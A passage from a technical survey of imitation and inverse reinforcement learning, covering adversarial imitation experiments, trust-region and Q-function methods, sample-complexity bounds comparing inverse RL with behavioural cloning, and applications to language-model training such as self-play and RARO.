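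A mismatch between the policy and the classifier can also undo earlier training. Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a behaviourally cloned policy to reduce environment interaction. In *OLLIE*, Yue, Hua and colleagues (2024) found that policies pretrained with several offline methods got worse at the start of adversarial training. They traced this to the classifier, which starts with random weights and so gives the pretrained policy meaningless costs. The early decline disappeared when they first trained the classifier on more than 100 trajectories from the pretrained policy.

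### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested the algorithm on nine control tasks. Three were small classic problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The other six used the physics simulator MuJoCo and ranged from Reacher, a two-jointed arm, to a humanoid. They trained the expert policies with TRPO on each task's true cost. Each demonstration trajectory contained about 50 state-action pairs.

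The baselines were behavioural cloning and two apprenticeship methods that restrict the cost to weighted sums of features: feature expectation matching, which uses Abbeel and Ng's class of costs, and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning, which uses Syed and Schapire's. All methods trained policy networks of the same size, and the adversarial algorithm and the two apprenticeship methods had the same amount of environment interaction. The table gives the average returns on the five larger tasks, with the smallest set of demonstrations for each.

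| Task (trajectories) | Cloning | Feature matching | Game-theoretic | Adversarial | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah (4) | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper (4) | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker (4) | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant (4) | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid (80) | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

Ho and Ermon report that their algorithm almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance on these five tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the expert scores 100%. Its lowest reported average is 72%, for the ant with 18 trajectories. Both apprenticeship methods did worse than random actions on the ant, which suggests that their features could not represent the expert's behavior.

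The results on the smaller tasks were closer. Ho and Ermon write that their adversarial algorithm always beat the baselines on the three classic problems, but in their figures feature matching is slightly ahead in several cases, by much less than the variation between runs. On Reacher, behavioural cloning did better than the adversarial algorithm when there were few demonstrations. With four trajectories, behavioural cloning averaged −11, while the adversarial algorithm averaged −67, below the random policy's −43. An entropy weight of 0.001 raised the adversarial algorithm's average to −32.

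Reacher was the only task with any entropy term, so the other tasks lacked the uniqueness that the theorem requires. The algorithm can still succeed on them because it keeps the policy it has reached instead of reconstructing it from the final cost. The results are therefore evidence for matching occupancy measures by alternating steps, but not for the theorem's claim that the recovered cost leads back to the expert.

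The experiments also give little evidence of how reliably training succeeds. For the classic problems and Reacher, the averages cover seven policies trained from different random starting weights. For the five larger tasks, they cover 50 runs of a single trained policy.

### A local policy step that is globally optimal

In *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) return to dual ascent but avoid solving the inner problem from scratch. They make only a small change to the policy, then find the cost for which the new policy is soft-optimal.

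Their objective is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's and expert's visits, multiplied by a weight β, minus causal entropy. Suppose the current policy π_i is soft-optimal for the cost c_i and has visits ρ_i. The method defines a target cost

t_i(s,a) = β log( ρ_i(s,a) / ρ_E(s,a) )

and moves a fraction ε of the way towards it, giving the provisional cost c̃ = c_i + ε(t_i − c_i). Finding the soft-optimal policy for c̃ could take a long search. The method instead minimises

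E_π[c̃] − H(π) + η Σ_s d_π(s) KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_i(·|s) ),

where the last term penalises moving away from π_i, and η is the Lagrange multiplier on a limit to that movement.

The divergence term equals η( −H(π) − E_π[log π_i] ), so the whole objective is E_π[c̃ − η log π_i] − (1+η)H(π). Dividing by 1+η shows that the new policy is soft-optimal, among all policies, for the cost

( c̃ − η log π_i ) / (1+η).

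Since π_i is soft-optimal for c_i, −log π_i equals c_i plus a shaping term, which has no effect on the policy. Replacing −log π_i with c_i gives

c_i + (ε/(1+η)) (t_i − c_i).

The local search has therefore found the globally soft-optimal policy for the cost reached by a smaller step in the same direction. The method records this corrected cost and discards c̃, so the next round again starts from a matched pair.

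The driver who takes the ring road 80% of the time shows the effect. Suppose the learner starts with zero costs and chooses evenly between the roads, with β = 10. The target makes the river road's cost 10 × log 4 = 13.86 higher than the ring road's. A step of ε = 0.2 raises the difference to 2.77, and the soft-optimal policy for that cost takes the ring road 94% of the time, which is too often. With η = 9, the new policy takes it only 57% of the time. This policy is soft-optimal for a cost difference of 0.277, which a step of 0.2/10 = 0.02 would produce.

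Diwan and colleagues describe the improvement in the dual as monotonic, but their proof shows that the cost moves in an uphill direction, which ensures improvement only if the step is small enough. The proof also assumes that the learner solves the local problem exactly and knows the ratio of visits. In large environments a classifier estimates this ratio. Its output updates an accumulated cost, so a highly accurate classifier helps, whereas in adversarial training the classifier's output replaces the cost at each iteration. On the ant task, adversarial training typically failed when the classifier became nearly perfect, while the trust-region method stayed close to expert performance.

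The experiments covered eight tasks. Five used the MuJoCo half-cheetah, ant, walker, hopper and humanoid, and a sixth used a simulated four-legged Unitree robot. In the last two, a simulated Unitree humanoid had to learn walking and running from human motion-capture data that recorded movements but no actions. The baselines included generative adversarial imitation learning, its adversarial variants AIRL and AMP, and the non-adversarial methods LS-IQ and NEAR. Diwan and colleagues tuned each method for each task and ran it with 20 random seeds.

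Averaging the middle half of the normalised scores across tasks gives 0.788 for the trust-region method and 0.330 for generative adversarial imitation learning, a 2.4-fold difference. LS-IQ scored 0.180 and AIRL 0.169. The trust-region version that scored 0.788 departs slightly from the theory, because it limits how far the policy can change in each state separately and uses the largest multiplier it finds. A version that follows the theory exactly, with η as a fixed or scheduled penalty, scored 0.629.

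Adding the same limit on policy movement to adversarial training did not produce these gains, nor did storing old classifiers without correcting the cost. This supports the paper's explanation that the gains come from the explicit dual step. The best version needs more computation and uses an average of 7.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1.1 for generative adversarial imitation learning.

Diwan and colleagues also tested whether the cost was useful without the policy learned alongside it. They froze the cost and trained a new policy from scratch, first in the original environment and then under changed dynamics. The table gives the normalised scores under the changed dynamics.

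| Change | Trust-region method | AIRL | NEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze flipped | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Ant's front legs shortened and disabled | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Half-cheetah in a headwind of 5 m/s | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Half-cheetah in Martian gravity | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

These tests restricted costs to linear functions of learned features, which may explain part of the success. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that the usual ambiguity of recovered costs also affects their method. Even retraining in the original environment lowered the hopper's score from 0.49 to 0.36 and the ant's from 0.91 to 0.63, although an exact dual optimum would have reproduced the original policy.

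### Learning a soft Q-function

IQ-Learn removes the inner problem by changing the unknown. For a known cost, finding the soft value V takes repeated calculation. If the table Q(s,a) is known instead, the soft recursion gives V and the soft-optimal policy π_Q directly, and the cost is

c_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

Each Q gives one cost, and each cost gives one Q. The minimum over policies in the dual function is Σ_s p₀(s)V(s), so the learner can maximise

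−ψ(c_Q) + Σ_s p₀(s) V(s) − Σ_s,a ρ_E(s,a) c_Q(s,a)

over Q alone. Any Q already comes with its soft-optimal policy, so the search moves only among matched pairs of cost and policy.

Without the penalty ψ, this would just be a maximum-likelihood fit when the expert's visits are feasible. The penalty makes the fit depend on the dynamics, because it applies to c_Q, which depends on the next state.

Garg and colleagues state that the objective is concave in Q. For the squared penalty they use most, α Σ ρ_E c², this is true only where no cost is below −1/(2α). Below that value, lowering the expert's cost further adds more penalty than benefit, and the objective can curve upwards. The optimal cost is never below this limit, because it equals (ρ_π/ρ_E − 1)/(2α) and occupancy measures cannot be negative.

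With a small set of actions, a program can compute V directly. With continuous actions, the sum over actions in V becomes an integral that is usually too hard to compute, so IQ-Learn trains a second network to approximate π_Q. Both networks can be wrong, and then the policy no longer matches Q exactly. Garg and colleagues found that estimating V only at starting states led to overfitting, so they replaced that term with an equivalent average over recorded transitions, half from the expert and half from the learner.

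In its original tests with one expert trajectory, IQ-Learn came close to the expert on five MuJoCo tasks. It scored 5,227 on the humanoid task, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for generative adversarial imitation learning. On the hopper task, all methods scored above 3,200, so IQ-Learn's advantage was small. With 20 demonstrations, it also reached or approached expert level on three Atari games. Later, Chirra and colleagues described the performance of such non-adversarial methods as mixed, and LS-IQ, an extension of IQ-Learn, did worse than adversarial training in the aggregate results of Diwan and colleagues.

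### Value functions in ValueDICE and DemoDICE

Adversarial training needs new samples each time the policy changes, because the classifier compares the expert with the current learner. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, remove this need with a method called ValueDICE. They start from a formula for the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

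KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) = max over x of ( E_ρ_π[x] − log E_ρ_E[e^x] ),

where the visits are scaled to sum to 1 and x(s,a) acts as a cost. The first term requires samples from the learner. Now write

x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ E[ν(s′,a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the learner's choice there. As with potential shaping, these terms cancel along a run except for ν at the start. The first term becomes (1−γ) times the average of ν over starting states and the learner's actions there. The second term uses the expert's recorded transitions. The learner can evaluate both without running its policy.

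Training then alternates between updating ν to increase this expression and updating the policy to decrease it. The optimal x is log(ρ_π/ρ_E), up to a constant. If x is treated as a cost, ν is its Q-function, the expected discounted total cost from each state-action pair onwards, and the policy update favours actions with a low ν. This is still a minimax problem, and Garg and colleagues warn that ValueDICE may not converge.

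The logarithm also biases estimates from small batches. If e^x takes the values 1 and 9 equally often, the log of the average is log 5 = 1.61, but the average of the logs is 1.10. Taking the exponential of an expected next value causes a similar bias. Kostrikov and colleagues found that the first bias had a negligible effect in their setting and that single-sample estimates of the next value were good enough on their benchmarks. With one expert trajectory, ValueDICE matched or beat the best earlier method on every task except the walker.

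*SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) objects to these biases and to mixing old training data into the objective. Kostrikov and colleagues add the same data to both the learner's and the expert's visits, so a perfect match remains optimal. But when no policy can match the estimated visits, the best policy under the mixed objective may differ from the best policy under the original one.

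DemoDICE, which Kim, Seo and colleagues, in *DemoDICE*, designed for fully offline learning, uses duality in a different place. It assumes a few expert demonstrations and a larger set of imperfect ones. As Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, describe it, the method minimises

KL(ρ ‖ ρ_E) + α KL(ρ ‖ ρ_U)

over tables ρ that satisfy the flow constraints, where ρ_U describes all the recorded data and α > 0 keeps the learner near that data. This objective is convex in ρ but generally not in the policy.

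DemoDICE puts the match with the expert in the objective, so its only equality constraints are the flow constraints. It therefore has one multiplier per state, and these multipliers are values. Inverse reinforcement learning makes the match a set of constraints, with one multiplier per state-action pair, and those multipliers are costs.

If α is zero and the expert's table is feasible, the best table is ρ_E even without the flow constraints. Enforcing the constraints changes nothing, so their multipliers can all be zero, whatever the expert's goal is.

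The method does use a cost, c = log(ρ_U/ρ_E), but a classifier estimates it from the data before the optimisation starts. With V(s) as the multipliers, the best table satisfies

ρ(s,a)/ρ_U(s,a) ∝ exp( ( V(s) − c(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ) / (1+α) ).

The learner then fits a policy by behavioural cloning on all the recorded pairs, weighting each pair by this ratio. An imperfect demonstration can therefore contribute good actions, including actions that lead back to states the expert visits. The dual problem is an unconstrained convex minimisation over V, so it avoids the alternating steps of adversarial training.

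Yue and colleagues derive the α = 0 version from its full Lagrangian. If every state is reachable, some policy visits every state-action pair, so Slater's condition holds and there is no duality gap. They rewrite the dual to remove the sampling bias. Its solution gives ρ/ρ_U and the classifier gives ρ_E/ρ_U, which together determine the best adversarial classifier, ρ/(ρ + ρ_E). Online training can then start with this adversarial classifier instead of a random one that doesn't match the pretrained policy. In their experiments, it often reached expert level within ten episodes.

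### What neural networks break

The convexity in all these arguments applies to tables of visits, costs or values, and does not carry over to the weights of the networks that represent them. It can fail even with a single weight. Suppose the learner takes the ring road with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The squared mismatch (p − 0.8)² is convex in p, but as a function of θ it flattens out at both ends. At θ = −10 the learner almost never takes the ring road, but the slope is only about −0.00007, so gradient descent barely moves. Larger networks can also have local minima.

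A limited network can also bring back a duality gap. Suppose an expert takes the ring road half the time and the river road the other half, but the learner can represent only the two policies that always take the same road. If costs lie between −1 and 1, the worst-case cost function for either policy gives a mismatch of 1. But if the cost function is chosen before the policy, one of the roads always has a cost no higher than the expert's average, so the dual value is at most 0. The gap is 1 because the set of available occupancy tables contains only two points.

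Tossing a coin before each trip to choose between the two policies closes the gap, because it averages their visits. Theory about alternating methods therefore usually concerns the average of the policies produced during training.

The argument uses regret, which measures how much worse a player did, on average over all rounds, than it would have done with its best single choice in hindsight. Let f(ρ,c) be the objective, convex in ρ and concave in c. Suppose that after T rounds the policy side has average regret at most ε₁ and the cost side at most ε₂. Writing ρ̄ and c̄ for the averages over the rounds, we get

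max_c f(ρ̄,c) − min_ρ f(ρ,c̄) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂.

This holds because convexity bounds the first term from above by the average payoff plus ε₂, and concavity bounds the second from below by the average payoff minus ε₁. If both regrets go to zero, the averages approach a saddle point. The argument does not require the networks to be convex in their weights, but it does require training to achieve low regret, which usually cannot be proved for neural networks.

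For the cost update of dual ascent, the averages obey an even simpler rule. Adding up T updates gives

ρ̄ − ρ_E = (c_T − c_0) / (αT),

however the policies were chosen. As long as the costs stay bounded, the average visits must approach the expert's.

The last policy may not do the same. In an example with a single cost c on the ring road and no entropy term, both sides take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, starting with the learner at 90% for the ring road and c = 0. The probability and the cost circle the saddle point, and their distance from it grows by about 0.5% per step. After 100 steps the learner takes the ring road 66% of the time, but its average over those steps is 79%. Adding causal entropy with weight 1 damps this motion, and steps of the same size converge if they start near the saddle point. Most of the 2016 experiments set the entropy weight to zero, which removes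 the damping.

To use the average, a program has to store many networks and pick one at random before each run. Averaging the networks' weights would give a different policy. Adversarial training normally overwrites the policy at each iteration, so the guarantee for the average does not apply to the network it keeps. This matters because returns can fluctuate during training, as those of generative adversarial imitation learning did on the ant in Diwan and colleagues' training curves. The returns of the trust-region method rose almost steadily.

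### Searching for a better training signal

Chirra and colleagues tried to make adversarial training more stable by changing the function that converts the classifier's output into a reward. They searched for a function that produced good policies in practice, whereas existing methods derive it from a divergence.

The search began with the functions from four existing methods, including generative adversarial imitation learning and AIRL. In each generation, a large language model received pairs of functions as code, with their scores, and combined the functions into new candidates. The program trained a policy with each candidate and measured the Wasserstein distance between its behaviour and the expert's. The candidates with the smallest distances became the next generation.

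Chirra and colleagues ran the search on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders, then tested the winning function on other simplified Atari games and on simulated robots, with ten demonstrations per task and 16 random seeds. In aggregate, it outperformed the four functions from which the search had started. It also worked with policy optimisation algorithms not used in the search.

The search did not require candidates to come from a convex divergence, so the winning reward need not be the dual cost of any matching problem, and Chirra and colleagues give up the theoretical guarantee of convergence. A perfect match is still a fixed point in tasks of fixed length. The ratio of visits is then 1 everywhere, so any reward that is a function of this ratio is constant, and all policies earn the same return. If episodes can end early, a constant reward can still change the policy, because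 a positive reward favours longer episodes and a negative one favours shorter ones.

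## Finite demonstrations and the comparison with behavioural cloning

Most algorithms that match occupancy measures need far more computation than behavioural cloning. The classical reason to use them anyway is that small errors in behavioural cloning compound over time, but results since 2024 have weakened this argument. Inferring a cost function can still help, mostly by making use of what the learner already knows about the cost function or the environment.

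### How copying errors compound

Suppose a learner copies a driver's route from recordings but takes a wrong turn at 1% of junctions. The recordings don't cover the streets off the route, so assume that the learner never finds its way back and makes an error at every junction from the wrong turn onwards. The expected number of errors is 0.53 on a trip of 10 junctions and 37 on a trip of 100, so a trip ten times as long has 70 times as many errors. If the learner could rejoin the route at the next junction, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 1.

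More generally, suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner errs in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. The learner makes about εT errors per run, and each can raise the cost of up to T steps, so the extra cost can grow like εT². *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) credits Ross and Bagnell (2010) with a three-state example of this quadratic growth.

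A learner that matches visits avoids the second factor of T. If its table of visits differs from the expert's by m in total, the two policies' expected costs differ by at most m/2 for any cost function with values between 0 and 1, because m already includes every step spent off the route. But to keep m small, the learner needs information about where its actions lead, either from a model of the dynamics or from trying them. Matching visits and training in the simulator, which cloning did not do, may both have contributed to the adversarial algorithm's large lead over cloning on the bigger tasks of 2016.

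### Counting whole trajectories

Maximum likelihood, the usual form of behavioural cloning, avoids the quadratic growth if one policy serves every step and the learner can represent the expert. Suppose the expert is deterministic, the learner chooses from a finite class Π that contains the expert's policy, and the total cost of any run lies between 0 and B. Foster and colleagues prove that with n recorded trajectories, the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

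8B log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1−δ. If each step costs at most 1, then B = T and the bound grows linearly with T. If the only cost is a single charge for failing, the length of the task drops out altogether.

The proof counts whole runs instead of single steps. Let p be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during a run. A run without disagreement adds no loss, so the learner's expected extra loss is at most Bp. The value of p is the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. The expert's recordings can therefore be used to estimate how often the learner will depart from the expert's behaviour in its own runs. A deterministic policy that disagrees with the expert on a fraction p of runs fits all n recordings with probability only (1−p)^n, so a large p is likely to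 be detected. To cover random policies too, the proof bounds p by the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of the learner's and the expert's trajectories. This distance is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

The classical calculation combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. An error rate of 1/n may mean that one run in n goes wrong at every step, which gives an average loss of T/n. It may also mean that every step of every run has a 1/n chance of going wrong, which can raise the average loss to about T²/n. But in the second case the n recordings contain about T examples of the correct action, and a single policy used at every step would have learned from them.

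If the learner instead fits a separate policy for each step, an example at one step does not help at another. Then log|Π| grows in proportion to T, and the growth is quadratic again. Earlier work showed that no purely offline method can avoid quadratic growth in that case. Neural networks normally share their parameters across steps, so Foster and colleagues consider the linear bound the relevant one in practice.

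No other method can beat this linear growth for every expert. Foster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least of order T/n for some experts, even if the learner knows the dynamics and can ask the expert for advice during n runs. For example, suppose a driver starts from a second depot with probability 1/n each morning, and from there faces the same choice between two actions at every step, with a loss of 1 for each wrong choice. All n runs miss this depot with probability (1−1/n)^n, or about 37% for large n, and then even a learner that knows the dynamics has to guess which action is right.

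Random experts are harder to copy than deterministic ones. One morning's recording shows what a deterministic driver does at a junction, but if a driver takes the ring road 80% of the time, the share estimated from 100 mornings is typically off by 0.04, and halving this error takes 400 mornings. The bound for random experts therefore shrinks only as 1/√n, multiplied by a factor that depends on how much the expert's choices vary in value. In the worst case the learner needs on the order of T² trajectories, and Foster and colleagues show that no online or offline method can avoid this in general.

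They also varied the length of two tasks, a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, scaling the costs to keep the range of the total cost fixed. Cloning's loss did not grow with task length, and in BeamRider it fell slightly.

### A sample bound for inferred costs

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a comparable bound for inverse reinforcement learning in 2023. The cost is a weighted sum of d known features, the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, and no feature exceeds R in absolute value. If the expert is optimal for some cost in this class, then

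N = (32R²/ε²) log(2d/δ)

trajectories are enough to bring the learner within ε of the expert with probability at least 1−δ. The comparison uses the regularised objective under the expert's own cost. With R = 1, ε = 0.1, d = 100 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 3,200 × log 4,000, or about 26,500 trajectories. Each recording must also last log(ε/8R)/log γ steps, which is 437 steps at γ = 0.99.

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. With N trajectories, all d estimated feature totals lie within ε/4 of their true values with probability at least 1−δ. Cutting the trajectories short adds an error of at most ε/8, so for any cost function in the class, the estimate of the expert's cost is off by at most 3ε/8. This error can enter twice, once when the learner chooses a policy that matches the estimate and again when we compare that policy with the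 true expert, for a total of at most 3ε/4.

The number of states does not appear in the formula, and the number of features appears only inside a logarithm. But ε applies to visits scaled to sum to 1, so at γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.1 allows an error of 10 in the total discounted cost. Reducing that error to 0.1 requires ε = 0.001, which raises the number of trajectories to about 265 million. This bound therefore grows with the square of the horizon, like the classical bound for cloning. Both are upper limits, so neither shows how many demonstrations a method needs.

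The bound on the policy is looser. With entropy weight 1 and ε = 0.1, the total difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, averaged over the states the expert visits, is at most √0.2 ≈ 0.45, out of a maximum of 2.

### Inverse reinforcement learning as maximum likelihood

In their 2026 paper, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that inverse reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood often compute the same thing. Consider tasks that last a fixed number of steps, without discounting and with entropy weight 1. As before, any cost c can be written in terms of its soft values V and its soft-optimal policy π_c:

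c(s_t,a_t) = −log π_c(a_t|s_t) + V(s_t) − E[ V(s_{t+1}) | s_t,a_t ],

where V also depends on the number of steps left.

Now add this up along one recorded trajectory. The values would cancel, leaving only the one at the start, if every next state had exactly its expected value. Otherwise each step leaves a surprise,

V(s_{t+1}) − E[ V(s_{t+1}) | s_t,a_t ],

which is positive when the next state turns out worse than expected. The score that inverse reinforcement learning maximises is the average of V over starting states minus the average recorded cost. Substituting the sum into this score gives

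score(c) = average log-likelihood of the recorded actions under π_c − average total surprise,

where the total includes the surprise of the starting state.

For the cost c = −log π, the soft value is zero in every state, so every surprise is zero and the score is the log-likelihood of π. Therefore, inverse reinforcement learning over all costs of the form −log π, with π in some policy class, is behavioural cloning in that class. This holds for any finite set of recordings and any dynamics.

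For other cost classes, the surprises average to zero over the whole population of trajectories, which leaves the expected log-likelihood, as in the earlier formula for the dual. With unlimited data, inverse reinforcement learning therefore picks the maximum-likelihood policy among the soft-optimal policies that the class induces. The same is true with finite data if the dynamics and the starting state are deterministic, because then every surprise is zero.

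The two methods differ on finite data when the dynamics are random. In the earlier example, the bridge jammed on 15% of the recorded mornings instead of the usual 10%. If a jam raises the value of the next state by v, the average surprise is 0.05v, so inverse reinforcement learning favours costs that make v small. In effect, it treats some of the driver's bad luck as a preference for jams. Maximum likelihood over the induced policies is unaffected by the excess jams, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this problem is not always convex, while inverse reinforcement learning is. They leave open whether any method for random dynamics can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

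### Faster rates for linear costs

The same paper improves the rate for costs that are weighted sums of d bounded features. It measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's distribution over whole trajectories to the learner's. The gap between this divergence and the smallest value in the class falls as 1/n.

If the class contains the expert's cost and the dynamics are deterministic, the expected excess is about d/(2n) for d features and n trajectories, by the standard large-sample formula. With 100 features and 5,000 trajectories, the expected divergence is therefore about 0.01.

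The theorem assumes independent trajectories, a fixed task length, a positive entropy coefficient, bounded weights and an exact solution of the optimisation problem. The number of trajectories must also exceed a threshold, and every change in the weights must change the induced policy. This last condition excludes features that can be combined into a potential-shaping term. The expert need not visit every state or be optimal for any cost in the class.

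Even if the learner already knows the expert's weights approximately, there are experts for which its squared error in the weights is at least of order d/n with probability one half. This error is measured so that weights with more influence on the policy count for more. The lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors when the class contains the expert's cost and the dynamics are deterministic. With random dynamics, the upper bound can be larger than the lower one.

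The 2023 bound applied to the learner's regularised shortfall under the expert's cost. By the divergence formula, this shortfall is the reverse divergence between the two sets of trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the forward and reverse divergences are of the same size when the class contains the expert's cost. Reducing the shortfall to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as many trajectories, whereas the 2023 bound required a hundred times as many.

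For an arbitrary cost, the guarantee improves more slowly, as 1/√n. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.01 ensures only that a total cost between 0 and 1 differs by at most about 0.07. This rate matches the one for stochastic experts in the analysis of cloning, since soft-optimal experts are always stochastic. Cloning also reaches a rate of d/n in divergence if the logarithm of its policy is linear in d features, up to normalisation.

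### Where an advantage can come from

If behavioural cloning is inverse reinforcement learning with costs −log π, any advantage another imitation method has over it must come from a better cost class, from how the method approximates the expert when its policy class does not contain the expert's policy, or from knowledge of the dynamics.

A well-chosen cost class can reduce estimation error, as in a road network with 100 junctions and two roads at each. Cloning with a separate probability at each junction has 100 numbers to estimate. If the driver trades off only travel time and tolls, a cost function has two, the weights on time and tolls. For 1,000 trips, the large-sample formula gives an expected divergence of about 0.05 for cloning and 0.001 for the inferred cost. The learner needs the map to turn the two weights into a route, so the advantage also depends on knowing the dynamics. If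 the driver follows habits that no combination of time and tolls explains, cloning does better.

Knowing the cost does not help much if the learner does not know the dynamics, because the cost identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) construct two-step tasks in which the learner knows the cost exactly but not where its actions lead. The amount of interaction it needs still grows in proportion to the number of states, even if it can ask the expert for advice.

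Their main question is what a learner gains by asking the expert what to do in the states it reaches itself. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner may practise in the environment, but it has only recordings of the expert and does not query them. DAgger, an established method that does use queries, trains the policy to copy the expert's answers.

Viano and colleagues find that queries reduce what the learner has to represent. Their algorithm, OVI, needs a class of functions that contains the expert's value function, which gives the expected total reward of each action if the expert takes over afterwards. It does not need a class that contains the expert's policy, which can be much harder to represent. Suppose an expert driver chooses between two equally good roads according to the colour of the car in front. A learner that copies the policy has to model the colour, but the value function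 does not depend on it.

OVI trains the policy one step at a time. It runs the steps already trained, records the states it reaches, and asks the expert for an action in each. It then alternates between choosing the value function that most favours the expert's actions over the learner's and shifting the learner towards actions with high values. The learner's total shortfall is the sum, over the states it visits, of the difference in value between the expert's actions and its own, so the comparison requires the expert's actions in those states. Viano and colleagues prove that an offline learner, which cannot query the expert, may need a number of recordings proportional to the number of states, even in a two-step task with only two candidate value functions.

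In four small control tasks, learners with hidden layers of 2 to 64 neurons learned to imitate an expert with hidden layers of 64. Offline methods had ten recorded trajectories, and methods that could query the expert had ten rounds of queries. When the learner's layers also had 64 neurons, behavioural cloning and DAgger both performed well, which fits the analysis by Foster and colleagues. Both got worse as the learner's network shrank, and OVI did best at every width.

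In another environment, OVI approached the expert's return while its distribution over trajectories got no closer to the expert's. Matching the expert's visits guarantees equal performance but is not always necessary for it.

### Language models

In a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to train on demonstrations, is therefore behavioural cloning. Each step appends the token to the text, so the dynamics are known and deterministic. The prompts are random, but their surprise cancels if the learner is scored on the same prompts as the expert. Maximum likelihood and inverse reinforcement learning therefore agree on finite data for the policies that a cost class induces.

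Because each state contains the whole history, the frequency of visits to a text gives the probability of writing it. Matching these frequencies at the token level therefore matches the probability of every complete response, and preserves the information about whole trajectories that occupancy matching usually loses. A finite dataset covers the possible texts very sparsely, since most texts longer than a few tokens appear in it at most once.

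Response-level methods treat the whole response as one action. This doesn't change the condition for an exact match, because a cost on the final token can depend on the entire response. But it means the learner can score a response without scoring each token. Feature-level methods require a weaker match, since two very different sets of responses can have the same average length or helpfulness.

### Self-play on whole responses

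The self-play methods that Li and colleagues analyse work at the response level. Their own version treats β log(π/π_k) as a reward, where π_k is the model from the previous round. It uses least squares to fit this reward to a fixed positive value on reference responses and to the negative of that value on responses from π_k.

If rewards lie between −R and R and the model and reward classes can represent the solution, the duality gap after K rounds is at most of order R²/√K. Because the bound grows with R, it favours a regulariser that keeps rewards small. As with other alternating methods, the guarantee covers only the average over all rounds.

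Li and colleagues trained three models on 50,000 conversations and tested them on four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. The table gives the average scores after three rounds.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 63.2 | 72.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.9 | 64.3 | 73.3 |
| SPIN, an earlier self-play method | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.4 |
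| Self-play with bounded rewards | 66.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 |

The gain over fine-tuning is 0.7 to 1.8 points, and SPIN does no better than fine-tuning on average. These benchmarks do not measure how closely the models match the reference responses, so the gains are weak evidence about imitation.

### Demonstrations that hide the reasoning

Sometimes the demonstrations leave out part of what the learner has to produce. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train models that reason in text before they answer, using demonstrations that contain only questions and final answers. The likelihood of an answer a to a question q is then

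π(a|q) = Σ_z π(a,z|q),

a sum over every possible reasoning text z, which is far too large to compute.

Inverse reinforcement learning avoids the sum because it needs only samples. If the reward depends only on the question and answer, reinforcement learning can train the learner to use whatever reasoning leads to high-reward answers. The reward's parameters follow the dual gradient, which compares the expert's answers with the learner's. In its exact form, this procedure still maximises the likelihood, so its advantage over cloning is that it is feasible.

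The practical method, RARO, departs from this derivation to make training stable. A single language model acts as both the learner and a critic. The critic sees one expert answer and one learner answer to the same question, and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. The learner earns a reward when the critic labels the learner's answer as the expert's, and a smaller reward for a tie.

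Cai and colleagues tested RARO on general mathematics problems, poetry and Countdown, where the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. For poetry, GPT-5 judges the model's poem against the expert's, and the score is the share of these comparisons that the model wins.

| Task and model size | Before training | Fine-tuning on answers | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
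| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | Not available |

On Countdown, fine-tuning stayed at about 41% however many tokens the model could use. RARO rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096, which suggests that the model had learned to search for answers. But RARO's success depends on the details of training. With the smallest model on the mathematics problems, RARO scored 41.3% and fine-tuning 35.7%, but RARO fell to 35.4% without the store of old answers used to train the critic.

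### Matching eight features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restrict the reward to a few named features. Their method, PARED, describes each response by its length, the proportions of five topics, and helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model. As in generative adversarial imitation learning, the reward comes from a classifier that keeps training as the policy changes. PARED's classifier is logistic and uses only these eight features, their squares and their pairwise products.

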